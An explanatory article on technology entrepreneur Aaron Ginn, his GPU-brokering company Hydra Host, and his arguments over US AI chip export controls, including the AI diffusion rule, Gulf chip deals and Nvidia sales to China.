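# Aaron Ginn on AI Chips, Computing Power and Technology Policy

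## Ginn's career and the business of Hydra Host

Aaron Ginn is an American technology entrepreneur and commentator. He runs Hydra Host, a company that rents out AI chips on behalf of the data centres that own them, and he co-founded the think tank Lincoln Network, which has been called the Foundation for American Innovation since 2023. Since about the start of 2025 he has argued in op-eds and interviews that the United States should sell AI chips as widely as it can, including to China, and should build computing power faster at home. His opponents hold that advanced chips are what Chinese AI developers lack most, and that selling them gives away an American lead. Ginn knows the chip market from running Hydra Host, and he stands to gain from much of what he recommends.

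### The chips and the export rules

The chips in dispute are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, which can also be split into simple calculations that run at the same time. A GPU with thousands of small cores therefore does this work far faster than an ordinary processor with a few dozen powerful ones. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells most of the GPUs that AI developers use. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs.

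Programmers using Nvidia's GPUs usually write for CUDA, a software platform the company released in 2007, rather than directly for the chip. Over nearly twenty years, developers have built libraries, tools and habits around CUDA. Moving to a rival such as Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting and retesting code, often with some loss of speed, so Nvidia's customers tend to keep buying its hardware. Ginn's case depends a good deal on how strong this effect is and whether it applies to Chinese customers too.

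AI firms use GPUs for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its billions of parameters using huge amounts of data. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of closely linked GPUs and lasts weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. One or a few servers can often handle an inference job, so the work can be done in smaller data centres that are far apart. That suits a company like Hydra, whose GPUs are spread across dozens of sites.

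In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make advanced chips, to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and continued to sell to China legally. In October 2023 the Department dropped the link-speed test, added a test of performance relative to the chip's area, and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United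 Arab Emirates, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

### From StumbleUpon to a think tank

Ginn comes from Fort Worth, Texas. According to *The Lockdown Skeptic They Couldn't Silence* (Finley, 2020), a sympathetic profile on the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, his paternal grandparents fled Communist China, and he studied Chinese at college and went to China as a Christian missionary. He worked in "growth", which means finding out which changes to a website or app bring in users and keep them. He led that work at StumbleUpon, which recommended web pages, and at the clothing retailer Everlane, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Aaron Ginn* (2023). He also spent several months on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign.

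An app for getting out the Republican vote kept crashing on election day, and Ginn blamed the campaign's managers. *Silicon Valley's conservatives try to up their game* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported his complaint that they did not know how to build a product or run a team of engineers. It also reported that he was trying to bring the technology industry's scattered conservatives and libertarians together as a community. In an early attempt, in June 2013, he helped to organise a 24-hour "liberty" programming contest at StumbleUpon's offices, with money from the Charles Koch Institute. *Charles Koch Stumbles In Silicon Valley*, from BuzzFeed News, reported that some colleagues were angry enough to look for other jobs and that StumbleUpon withdrew the use of its offices.

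Lincoln Labs, later Lincoln Network, grew out of events like this one. Ginn, Abrams and Johnson write in *Republican Reboot* that they founded it in 2013, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page gives the year as 2014. Ginn and Garrett Johnson ran it in their spare time while working full-time at start-ups, according to HuffPost's *Silicon Valley Conservatives Plan A Netroots For The Right*, published on the eve of its first conference. That conference, in San Francisco in July 2014, had around 200 attendees, many of them panellists, sponsors and journalists. Senator Rand Paul was the main draw, and the sponsors included Google and Microsoft. Kopytoff found that most of the organisation's own money came from Generation Opportunity, which got much of its funding from a group with ties to the Koch brothers.

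It has since become an ordinary Washington think tank, with research staff, fellowships and a software team. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, lists gifts in the late 2010s from Donors Trust, the Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust, all regular backers of free-market causes. Its current list of major supporters is broader and includes the Hewlett Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Knight Foundation. No chip maker is named on the list, though it ends with "many others". When the organisation changed its name in April 2023, Graves and Johnson (2023) explained in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* that it had outgrown its original purpose of hosting events to bring Washington and Silicon Valley together. They set out a programme that included government modernisation, research policy and strategic competition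 with China.

Ginn no longer sits on the Foundation's board. Its profile of him, dated April 2023, describes him as a former member, but someone evidently revised it later, because the 2024 tax filing still lists him as an unpaid director giving one hour a week. Grantable's *Foundation for American Innovation*, which compiles such filings, also shows revenue of $5.1 million for that year and a board that included Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025.

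Ginn's work and the Foundation's research are separate. Zach Graves replaced Johnson as executive director in 2022, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023), and the staff and fellows under Graves produce the reports. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) listed dozens of papers, official comments and articles in its letter for the first quarter of 2026, and Ginn wrote none of them. The Foundation lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no position as an institution. Ginn and the Foundation's researchers have disagreed about chip sales to China.

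Before he wrote about chips, Ginn drew a large audience with a March 2020 essay that called the response to COVID-19 hysterical. The essay had 2.6 million page views in a day, according to Finley, before the publishing site Medium removed it. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) recounts that the biologist Carl Bergstrom was still posting a detailed critique when Medium took the essay down.

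### How Hydra Host earns money

Hydra Host began in 2021 as a service for cryptocurrency miners and then turned to AI, as did CoreWeave and Nscale, two larger GPU rental companies. Johnson joined Ginn there too, and Hydra Host's *We're Building the Infrastructure Layer of the AI Economy* lists him as chief operating officer. The company says its mission is to "commoditize and financialize compute", and it sets itself against the three big cloud providers. Its product is Brokkr, software it launched in October 2023 as a marketplace for data centres and renters. Hydra Host's *Introducing Brokkr* (2023) explains that the name is a pun on "broker" and a blacksmith in Norse myth.

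An independent data centre may have a few hundred GPUs and too few customers. Ariel Deschapell, another co-founder, told Refresh Miami that such operators don't know how to find customers and have no cloud software of their own. Hydra brings them customers and supplies the software, Brokkr, which sets up each server by installing the renter's chosen operating system, configuring the disks and running the renter's start-up scripts. The renter gets the whole physical machine ("bare metal") rather than a share of one. The owner can offer the machine on a long contract, list it on the open marketplace, or use the same system to rent it to its own customers. Owners can also rent out idle capacity at a discount of 20 to 50 per cent and keep the right to take it back. During the rental, Brokkr meters use, sends invoices, handles payment and watches for faults, according to Hydra Host's *Brokkr.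 Monetization Platform for Bare Metal GPU Infrastructure*. The owner keeps the hardware and most of the rent. Hydra takes a cut, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is backing a startup*. Ginn has also proposed Brokkr as a check on chip smuggling.

Hydra's second line of business, helping data centres buy GPUs, bears more directly on chip policy. It offers "direct access" to Nvidia's hardware, plans the site, and arranges loans that, by the company's own account, range from $15 million to more than $250 million. Hydra can therefore earn money when a data centre buys chips as well as when customers rent them.

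Hydra Host pools GPUs that other people own. "We do not own a single GPU", the company wrote in *Tokens Are the New Oil. We're Building the Refinery* (2026), a post that also promotes GPUs to investors as a lasting asset. Hydra therefore avoids having to raise the billions that a cloud company needs for its own machines, as SiliconANGLE's *GPU infrastructure management startup Hydra Host raises $100M* (2026) stresses. If the chips fall in value, the owners and their lenders bear the loss. Hydra's rental income depends on how many GPUs are on the network, how much of the time they are rented out, at what rent, and what share Hydra keeps. The Next Web judges that a thin-margin marketplace of this sort does well in a boom and very badly in a bust.

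In February 2025 the company announced a funding round led by Flume Ventures, the firm of Sun Microsystems co-founder Scott McNealy, and two of Hydra's own customers also invested, according to Hydra Host (2025). TBPN Digest's *HydraHost raises $8M at a $500M SAFE cap* (2025), an apparently machine-made summary of news from a technology talk show, reports that investors put in $8 million in return for shares at a later round, priced at a company value of no more than $500 million. The same summary is the only source for an aim often attributed to Ginn, to have a million GPUs under management within two years, so that claim deserves caution. In Lenovo's *Hydra Host revolutionizes how cloud data centers deliver GPU compute*, Nick Sedar, who heads business development, described a looser goal of becoming the world's largest distributor of bare-metal GPUs.

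Hydra Host raised $100 million on 15 June 2026 in a round led by Kindred Ventures, with Nvidia, ARK Invest, Founders Fund and others also investing (Hydra Host, 2026). The Next Web, citing the news site The Information, puts the company's valuation at close to $800 million. It sees Nvidia's investment as part of the chipmaker's wider habit of funding companies that keep up demand for its chips.

How large the business is remains surprisingly hard to say. Nearly all the figures come from the company, and they don't line up.

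| Source | Data centres | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra Host, funding post, February 2025 | not given | 29,648 |
| TBPN Digest, February 2025 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Hydra Host, Brokkr page, undated | over 40 | about 20,000 |
| Hydra Host, press release, 15 June 2026 | over 50 | not given |
| Hydra Host, company post, 15 June 2026 | over 60, in 18 countries | not given |
| Hydra Host, summary of services, undated | over 93 "locations" | not given |

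The February 2025 figure of 29,648 is exactly eight times the 3,706 servers in the same post, so the company probably counted servers and multiplied. It is also about twice the number in the talk-show summary of the same week. The larger figure may include machines for which Hydra only brokered a deal, while the smaller one covers machines running its software, but this is a guess. The two counts of data centres from 15 June 2026 can both be true, since sixty is more than fifty, and a "location" may not be the same as a partner's data centre. The lack of a GPU total in either June announcement is more telling, since they came sixteen months into the two years in which Ginn reportedly hoped to reach a million.

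### What Ginn stands to gain

More GPUs in more independent data centres means more business for Hydra, so Ginn gains from almost any policy that puts them there. His interest is most direct in policy on chip sales to friendly countries. Hydra says that it works in 18 of them and that governments across the Western Hemisphere are building on its platform. It also markets "sovereign AI", meaning national computing centres, and includes export-control compliance in the package. A rule that limits how many chips such a country may import also limits what Hydra can do there.

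Ginn's commercial interest in chip sales to China is less straightforward. Hydra lists Asia among its regions without naming China, and as long as Nvidia's chips are scarce, one sold to a Chinese buyer may be one that Hydra's partners cannot have. Ginn might therefore do better if China got none. But Nvidia wants to sell there, and because it is now Hydra's supplier, partner and shareholder, Hydra has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Nvidia invested more than a year after Ginn began to write about chips, so the investment can't explain why he started, although Hydra's business relied on demand for Nvidia's GPUs well before then.

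He has been open about part of this. In a Fox News op-ed calling for a military supercomputer, which appeared by early February 2025, he mentioned Hydra Host and acknowledged a "personal interest in America scaling its AI and GPU dominance". That disclosure is clear enough for an article about what the Pentagon should buy, but it does not cover exports. Hydra also uses his policy writing to promote itself. In its funding announcement of 10 February, the company cited the op-ed as an example of Ginn's "thought leadership" and said it hoped to work alongside the Trump administration.

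Ginn's business interest does not show that he is wrong. Whether Chinese firms would switch to Huawei if they could not buy from Nvidia depends on how many chips Huawei can make and what it costs to leave CUDA, not on who is making the argument. His interest matters where readers would otherwise have to take his word, as with figures from Hydra's own network or forecasts of demand, and it is a reason to look for evidence he leaves out. American AI labs that favour strict controls deserve the same scrutiny, since they compete with Chinese labs. Ginn was promoting markets over regulation in 2013, eight years before Hydra existed, so he did not adopt his politics to suit the company. But he has argued for chip exports only while running a business that gains from them.

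## The AI diffusion rule and chip sales to friendly countries

In its final days, the Biden administration extended chip controls from a few dozen countries to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, but exempted some buyers and capped sales to others. The Bureau wanted companies to build the huge clusters that train the most advanced models only where the risk of theft or resale was low. It also wanted to close a gap in the earlier controls that had let Chinese companies buy restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence.

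### How the rule worked

The Bureau sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and analysts called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and Canada; in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland; in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | Generally no licence, once the buyer had certified how it would use the chips |
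| Second | Every country not in the other two tiers | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national cap, more for approved companies |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, plus Macau | Earlier strict controls unchanged |

Most of the complexity was in the second tier. A company there could receive chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 on the same scale. The annual limit equals about 1,700 of the newer H100s, which Burga values at $42.5 million in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

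Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national allocation for 2025 to 2027. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the allocation at around 50,000 H100s. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that all exporters drew on the same allocation, so a big early order from Amazon would leave less for other exporters. A government could get a larger allocation by giving Washington assurances.

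A company that wanted still more could apply to become a "validated end user". It had to secure its buildings, protect its model weights (a model's trained parameters) against theft, account for its chips twice a year and admit American inspectors. A company based in the first tier needed only one authorisation to build throughout the second tier. In return, it had to keep 75 per cent of its AI computing power in first-tier countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A company based in the second tier needed a separate authorisation for each country.

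This might have meant less paperwork for the largest American cloud companies. Heim pointed out that Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates and now needed only one approval. The burden fell on smaller operators in second-tier countries, the kind of customer Hydra Host looks for.

The rule only partly dealt with remote use. First-tier buyers had to certify that they would not rent customers based outside the tier enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. But much smaller amounts are still useful, and Heim warned that Chinese firms could keep logging in to data centres abroad.

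### Portugal, Switzerland, Yemen and Ukraine

TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn on Nvidia GPU exports, the AI Belt and Road* (2025), a machine-made summary of an interview on 13 May 2025, reports that Ginn objected to the rule putting Portugal, Switzerland, Austria and Mexico in a restricted tier with genuine bad actors. He complained that it lumped Portugal and Switzerland with Yemen and Ukraine.

That accurately describes the lists. Neither Portugal nor Switzerland was among the favoured countries, and Bean, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, places both in the second tier with Poland, Israel and India. Ukraine, which the United States was arming at the time, was also in the second tier. Yemen appears to have been there too, since it was not on the Commerce Department's list of arms-embargoed countries.

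But it is less damning than it sounds, because the second tier held every country that wasn't on either of the other lists. The third tier held the adversaries the rule was aimed at, chiefly China and Russia. A Swiss company could still buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and apply for many more.

The choice of favoured countries is hard to defend. The Bureau named two tests, whether a government had acted to prevent diversion and whether local firms would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It is difficult to see why Ireland passed and Portugal, a founding member of NATO, did not. But moving a few countries between tiers could fix such a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended roughly this, keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better.

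Ginn has also misstated which countries the rule restricted. According to an automatic transcript, he told TBPN, a technology talk show, in June 2025 that the United States had cut half the Dutch economy off from GPUs, but the Netherlands was in the rule's first tier.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The formal process was slower, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked on 28 July, still contained the first-tier list. The announcement meant that Portugal and Switzerland would go on buying chips without a licence, as they had before January. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates still needed licences under the October 2023 requirement, so the announcement settled much less for them.

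### Ginn's case for exports

*The Case for Exporting American AI* (Ginn, 2025) appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* two weeks after the announcement. Ginn argued that controls on China had failed because Chinese buyers had used loopholes to get billions of dollars' worth of American GPUs. Tighter rules on models or chipmaking equipment would fail too, he wrote, because Huawei would soon make good enough hardware without foreign suppliers. Even if Washington could not decide who gets AI infrastructure, he thought it could still influence who owns it and whose technology it runs on. He warned that a country that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that Chinese chips in an ally's data centre would expose that ally to spying and sabotage.

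The evidence about loopholes can also support the opposite argument. If billions of dollars' worth of chips reached China through other countries, selling more chips to those countries without new checks would probably send more to China. The Bureau had concluded from the same fact that it needed wider controls.

Ginn wants government intervention rather than free trade, including tariffs on imports of Chinese GPUs, a global registry of firms that use Huawei's AI infrastructure, and a standard under which American data must run on American chips. He also wants Washington to flag or blacklist data centres and AI firms that choose Huawei over Nvidia. He compares restrictions on who can sell and build AI infrastructure to swimming up a waterfall, but running his proposed registry would require knowing which chips are in which data centres around the world. The diffusion rule's chip counts and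 inspections were meant to collect much the same information, and only from companies that wanted favourable treatment in return. Washington had already taken a partly similar approach in guidance issued with the repeal, which warned that buying or using certain advanced Chinese chips could bring criminal penalties, according to Jenner & Block.

Ginn (2025), in *US needs a new Monroe Doctrine*, expanded the argument on Fox News that June. President Monroe had declared the Western Hemisphere closed to further European interference in 1823, when the United States was too weak to enforce this alone and relied on British sea power. Ginn proposes an equivalent for AI with three principles:

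1. Flood the world with American AI hardware, until American chips, software and standards are as hard to do without as the dollar.
2. Tie the Western Hemisphere to American AI. The United States would make semiconductors, power systems and data-centre equipment, while Mexico and other neighbours would do the lower-margin manufacturing.
3. Protect the Indo-Pacific by giving Japan, South Korea and Taiwan open access to American technology and customers. Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam are also "in play".

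In the essay, Ginn attacks tariffs for punishing allies and making imported parts more expensive, only weeks after he called for tariffs on Chinese GPUs. These positions are compatible because he thinks tariffs and export controls should target adversaries and spare friendly countries. That policy is harder to apply to friendly countries that also do business with China, as most of the countries in his third principle do.

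Ginn likes to compare Nvidia with Boeing. On TBPN he argued that every Boeing aircraft sold abroad gives America some leverage, and that Boeing and Airbus are so well established that COMAC, the Chinese planemaker, will need decades to compete. He added that owning a Mercedes does not teach anyone to build one, so Washington should restrict chipmaking tools but allow sales of the chips themselves.

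Ginn is right that a buyer learns little about manufacturing from a finished GPU. But his critics worry mainly about what the buyer does with it, such as training a model for an army, which doesn't require knowing how to make the chip. Chips also give less leverage over the buyer than aircraft do. An airline can't safely fly for long without approved parts, whereas a GPU keeps working if Nvidia stops supporting it, though its owner may miss software updates and the next generation of chips. Aircraft are also hard to hide. Ginn himself said in the same interview that planes and chipmaking machines are easier to control than something a person can carry in a backpack.

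### The Gulf deals

Ginn's main example was President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar would get AI chips and, by Ginn's account, invest more than $1 trillion in the American economy in exchange. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced that it would receive 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Fortune's *What an Nvidia Humain deal does for Saudi Arabia* (2025). A preliminary agreement with the Emirates covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, several times the 50,000 H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed a second-tier country by default over three years. Blackwells are also more powerful than H100s.

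The Gulf states have money and energy, so they can credibly threaten to buy chips elsewhere. Hydra Host's *Advancing American Interests with GPU Exports to the Middle East*, an unsigned company post, argues that energy is becoming the main limit on computing power and that the United States has used up most of its easy sites for data centres. It notes that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kuwait pump nearly 17 per cent of the world's oil. Oil output is only a rough guide to how many data centres a country can run, since they need power stations and grid connections, but these countries can afford to build both. Whether they would have turned to Huawei depends on whether it had enough chips to export.

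Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, objected that a data centre in the Gulf would create jobs that belonged in Pennsylvania or Ohio. Ginn replied that this missed the point because the deals extend American influence, but that doesn't answer Khanna's objection. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis made a better argument on ChinaTalk in January. He said that the West was short of data-centre space, so many of the chips kept out of other countries would have had nowhere to go. On that reasoning, a Gulf data centre would take many jobs from Ohio only if the bottleneck were chips rather than power and buildings. The diffusion rule's 75 per cent requirement had been a hedge against that possibility.

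The more serious worry was that chips would be diverted to China. Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs* warned that separate deals with each government could fragment the controls and make it easier for chips to leak. On TBPN, Ginn said it was bizarre to equate selling to the Gulf with giving chips to China, since the flight takes twelve hours, and that the idea insulted the Saudis, who would use the chips themselves. But distance offers little protection, because smugglers can fly servers to China and Chinese companies can rent them over the internet without moving them. Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of several cloud companies outside China.

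### Software that watches the chips

Hydra Host takes diversion more seriously than Ginn did on air. It proposes installing its Brokkr software along with the exported hardware, to keep a live record of the GPUs at each authorised site and raise an alert if any are disconnected. Hydra, which would be selling the software, argues that this assurance could allow Washington to relax its controls on the Gulf.

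An alert like this would be useful because inspectors who visit twice a year may discover a theft months late, while software can report a missing server within minutes. But a missing signal could also mean a power cut, a broken cable or a repair, so somebody has to go and look. The software can't tell where a removed chip has gone or stop it from working there. It also relies on the data centre, whose operator may be the smuggler and might feed it false reports. Above all, it raises no alarm when a Chinese customer uses a GPU that has never left its rack. Brokkr handles rentals and invoices, so it could perhaps help check who the customers are, but Hydra doesn't propose this in its post.

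Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would build the location check into the chip. Trusted servers near the approved site send the chip a short message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can only delay the reply, so to fake the chip's location he would need another machine near the server to answer in its place. That is very hard if the chip signs its replies with a secret key that nobody can copy. Burga concedes that taking a chip offline is easy, but then its location can no longer be confirmed, and inspectors know which site to visit.

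Burga's proposal also differs from Hydra's in what exporters would get in return for added security. In countries where he suspects smuggling, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, he would cut the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100s per company to 200. Chips with approved security features would keep the full 1,700. If those features proved easy to defeat, the controls would be no looser than before, whereas Hydra would loosen them in reliance on the software. Burga also wants chips that slow down when their owner fails to renew an operating licence, which would both report a stolen chip and make it less useful. He would not rely on any of these safeguards for sales to China or Russia, whose governments could assign engineers to break them.

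Ginn's Monroe Doctrine essay suggests something similar when it calls for exported chips that are "hardened at the hardware level". The diffusion rule had already partly encouraged this. To win approval, a data-centre company based in a second-tier country had to be able to show that its chips had not left the country, and Burga notes that the Bureau named timed messages as one way to do so. The repeal removed this incentive to verify where chips are.

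### What replaced the rule

The Commerce Department had promised a much simpler rule. In March 2026, it denied reports suggesting that it was about to bring back something like the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. But new export rules were in preparation, and some of the ideas under discussion looked even more burdensome. Meanwhile, the US government has made policy largely country by country.

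The Emirates have done best. On 10 July 2026 the department let the Emirati government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include the Emirati AI firm G42, its subsidiary Core42, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other American firms operating in the country. The department moved the Emirates into a group of NATO members and other allies, citing Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The Emirates are the only member of the group outside the international export-control agreements. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

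This is close to what Ginn had asked for, and it goes further than Hydra's post, which offered monitoring in return for access. G42's earlier licences had been controversial partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would now be no room for that debate inside the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also cited reports of sensitive technology reaching China.

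It is much less clear how many chips have arrived in the Gulf than who may buy them. Humain's 18,000 chips were an announced order, though the summary of Ginn's May 2025 interview treats them as delivered. The hundreds of thousands for the Emirates were an upper limit. In October 2026, Nvidia said the Iran conflict had not changed its plans for the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). A month later, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi* (Hancock, 2026) warned that turmoil at Nvidia could complicate those plans.

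Policy has moved in the opposite direction in South-East Asia. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported on 26 November that American controls were meant to stop Chinese access to AI technology in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Ginn had named Malaysia and Singapore as countries to win over before China did.

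## Selling Nvidia chips to China

Ginn goes further on China than on the Gulf. He thinks the United States gains by selling Nvidia's chips even to its main rival, because Chinese companies that build their AI on them will come to depend on American technology. He made this case in the *Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2025, when the debate was about the H20 chip. Washington has since offered China a much stronger chip, and Beijing has mostly turned it down.

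### The lock-in argument

In *Don't Surrender China's AI Market*, Ginn (2025) defended Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, against two senators who had asked why Nvidia would enrich an authoritarian country's technology industry. Ginn replied that the sales would tie China's industry to America's. When a Chinese company buys Nvidia's GPUs, he argued, its engineers write code for CUDA, which makes it harder to switch to other chips, and whatever they share with other developers makes CUDA more useful. Huawei also doesn't get the customers whose money and bug reports would help it improve its Ascend chips. Under a ban, those customers have to buy from Huawei, which can then develop a product good enough to sell abroad. Ginn repeated his point that buying a product doesn't teach the buyer to make it, using a PlayStation as his example instead of a Mercedes.

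A week earlier, in *The Compute Cold War* (2025), Ginn had written that each American GPU a Chinese researcher uses takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker. That is true only if the Chinese chipmaker had a chip to sell. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, an extra Nvidia GPU adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. So the argument depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can produce. Ginn could answer that guaranteed demand helps Huawei finance factories for later years. That is plausible, but the harm to Huawei would then come after China had already gained the extra computing power.

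Some of the essay's own figures are awkward for him. Huawei's Ascend platform had 400,000 developers in 2021, 1.5 million in 2023 and 3.3 million by March 2025, compared with more than five million for American GPUs. Ginn blames export controls for this growth. But for much of that time Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A800 or H20, which both run CUDA, and the number of Ascend developers still grew eightfold. (Counts like these often include people who signed up once and never came back.)

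In *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the July op-ed. He wrote that American firms in telecommunications, cranes, self-driving cars and semiconductors have accused Chinese companies of stealing their technology, and that the Chinese companies then undercut them abroad. This is a weaker objection to chip sales than it looks, because Huawei already designs its own AI chips and most lacks the equipment to make them well, which it can't get by taking an H20 apart.

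### Z.ai and the eight H20s

Ginn returned to the subject in a 6 August op-ed, "China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy". Z.ai, a Beijing start-up, had just released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Ginn cited the model's ability to run on eight H20s as evidence that the controls had failed.

Eight H20s can run GLM-4.5 because the model fits in their memory. Its 355 billion parameters take up about 355 gigabytes if each is stored in eight bits, and eight H20s have 768 gigabytes in total, or 96 each. Training takes far more computing power. A common rule of thumb is that each token (a word or part of a word) of training text requires six operations per active parameter. GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, so training took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H20 performs at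 most 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so eight of them would have needed nearly 120 years to train the model at that speed.

The eight H20s are therefore not evidence of which chips Z.ai needed to build the model. Ginn wrote in a later letter that Z.ai's breakthroughs relied on chips more advanced than the H20 and that his op-ed had noted this. If so, Z.ai must have bought such chips before the rules tightened, rented them or obtained them through smugglers. Any of these routes would be a weakness in the controls, but Z.ai's reliance on advanced chips would also suggest that they matter a great deal.

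DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in January 2025, is a better example for Ginn. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an August 2025 interview, he argued that weaker chips had forced Chinese labs to become world leaders in efficiency. He is probably partly right, but an efficient lab can still do more with extra chips. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

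According to TBPN Digest's account of his May 2025 interview, Ginn also worried that China was giving its models away to get them into data centres everywhere, where they would be hard to displace, and that the United States was losing this part of the contest. This concern is hard to reconcile with selling chips to Chinese labs, because more Nvidia GPUs would help DeepSeek and Z.ai train better versions of the models he wants American ones to beat.

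### Replies in the *Journal* and from his own think tank

Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Liza Tobin answered the Z.ai op-ed with a letter, *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025). They described the controls as a speed bump rather than a brick wall. They objected mainly that Ginn assumes lock-in works in a Leninist dictatorship as it does in a free market. They wrote that China has spent decades replacing American suppliers with domestic ones, and that Xi Jinping backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted its exports. The Chinese government can order a company to leave CUDA even though the company may find it too expensive.

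Ginn's reply, which a reader copied into the comments under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*, did not address that objection. He argued that Pottinger and Tobin had confused buying a semiconductor with making one, and that Nvidia's hardware without CUDA is an expensive paperweight. They had also written that the H20 controls seemed to be working until Huang's lobbying reversed them, and Ginn correctly pointed out that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s to China since the ban. Neither side could learn much from a ban that had begun only that April, because a model released in July had been trained mostly on chips that were in place before then.

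Nvidia shared Ginn's reply on 15 August and wrote that he "gets it right". It became an investor in Hydra Host ten months later.

In September the Foundation for American Innovation published a commentary against the sales, *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025), which called hardware America's one undeniable advantage over China and described the H20 as formidable for running models for users. GLM-4.5, which runs on eight H20s, is a good example. Ginn seems to have accepted part of the argument. According to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025), he agreed in another August interview that having a model is different from being able to run it a trillion times a day across a population, but thought China would develop that ability regardless.

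### Chipmaking equipment

Ginn's view of controls on chipmaking equipment appears to have changed. In May 2025 he wrote that tighter controls would fail, but in June he told TBPN that the US should restrict the tools and sell the chips. In August he reportedly said that limits on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, were reasonable because the machines are enormous and cost around $200 million each. TBPN Digest reports that in December he wanted restrictions to focus on China's ability to make chips. These statements could be consistent if he supports the existing limits but doubts that stricter ones would help, though he doesn't seem to have said this.

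The later position is closer to the views of the Foundation's researchers. In *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony on its site, the Foundation defended America's own equipment controls and said the main weakness was that allies' rules were less strict. But the better these controls work, the weaker the lock-in argument becomes. If Huawei can't get the machines to make enough good chips, a ban on Nvidia's sales leaves many Chinese customers with nothing to buy, and Huawei gains much less from it.

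### Huawei's output

In the autumn of 2025, in *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, Ginn cited industry forecasts that Huawei would make more than 800,000 Ascend chips that year, and wrote that it was expected to make 5 million "910C-class" chips a year by 2026. The Ascend 910C was then Huawei's best AI chip. Ginn had put its inference capacity at about 60 per cent of an H100's, so 5 million of them would have the inference capacity of about 3 million H100s.

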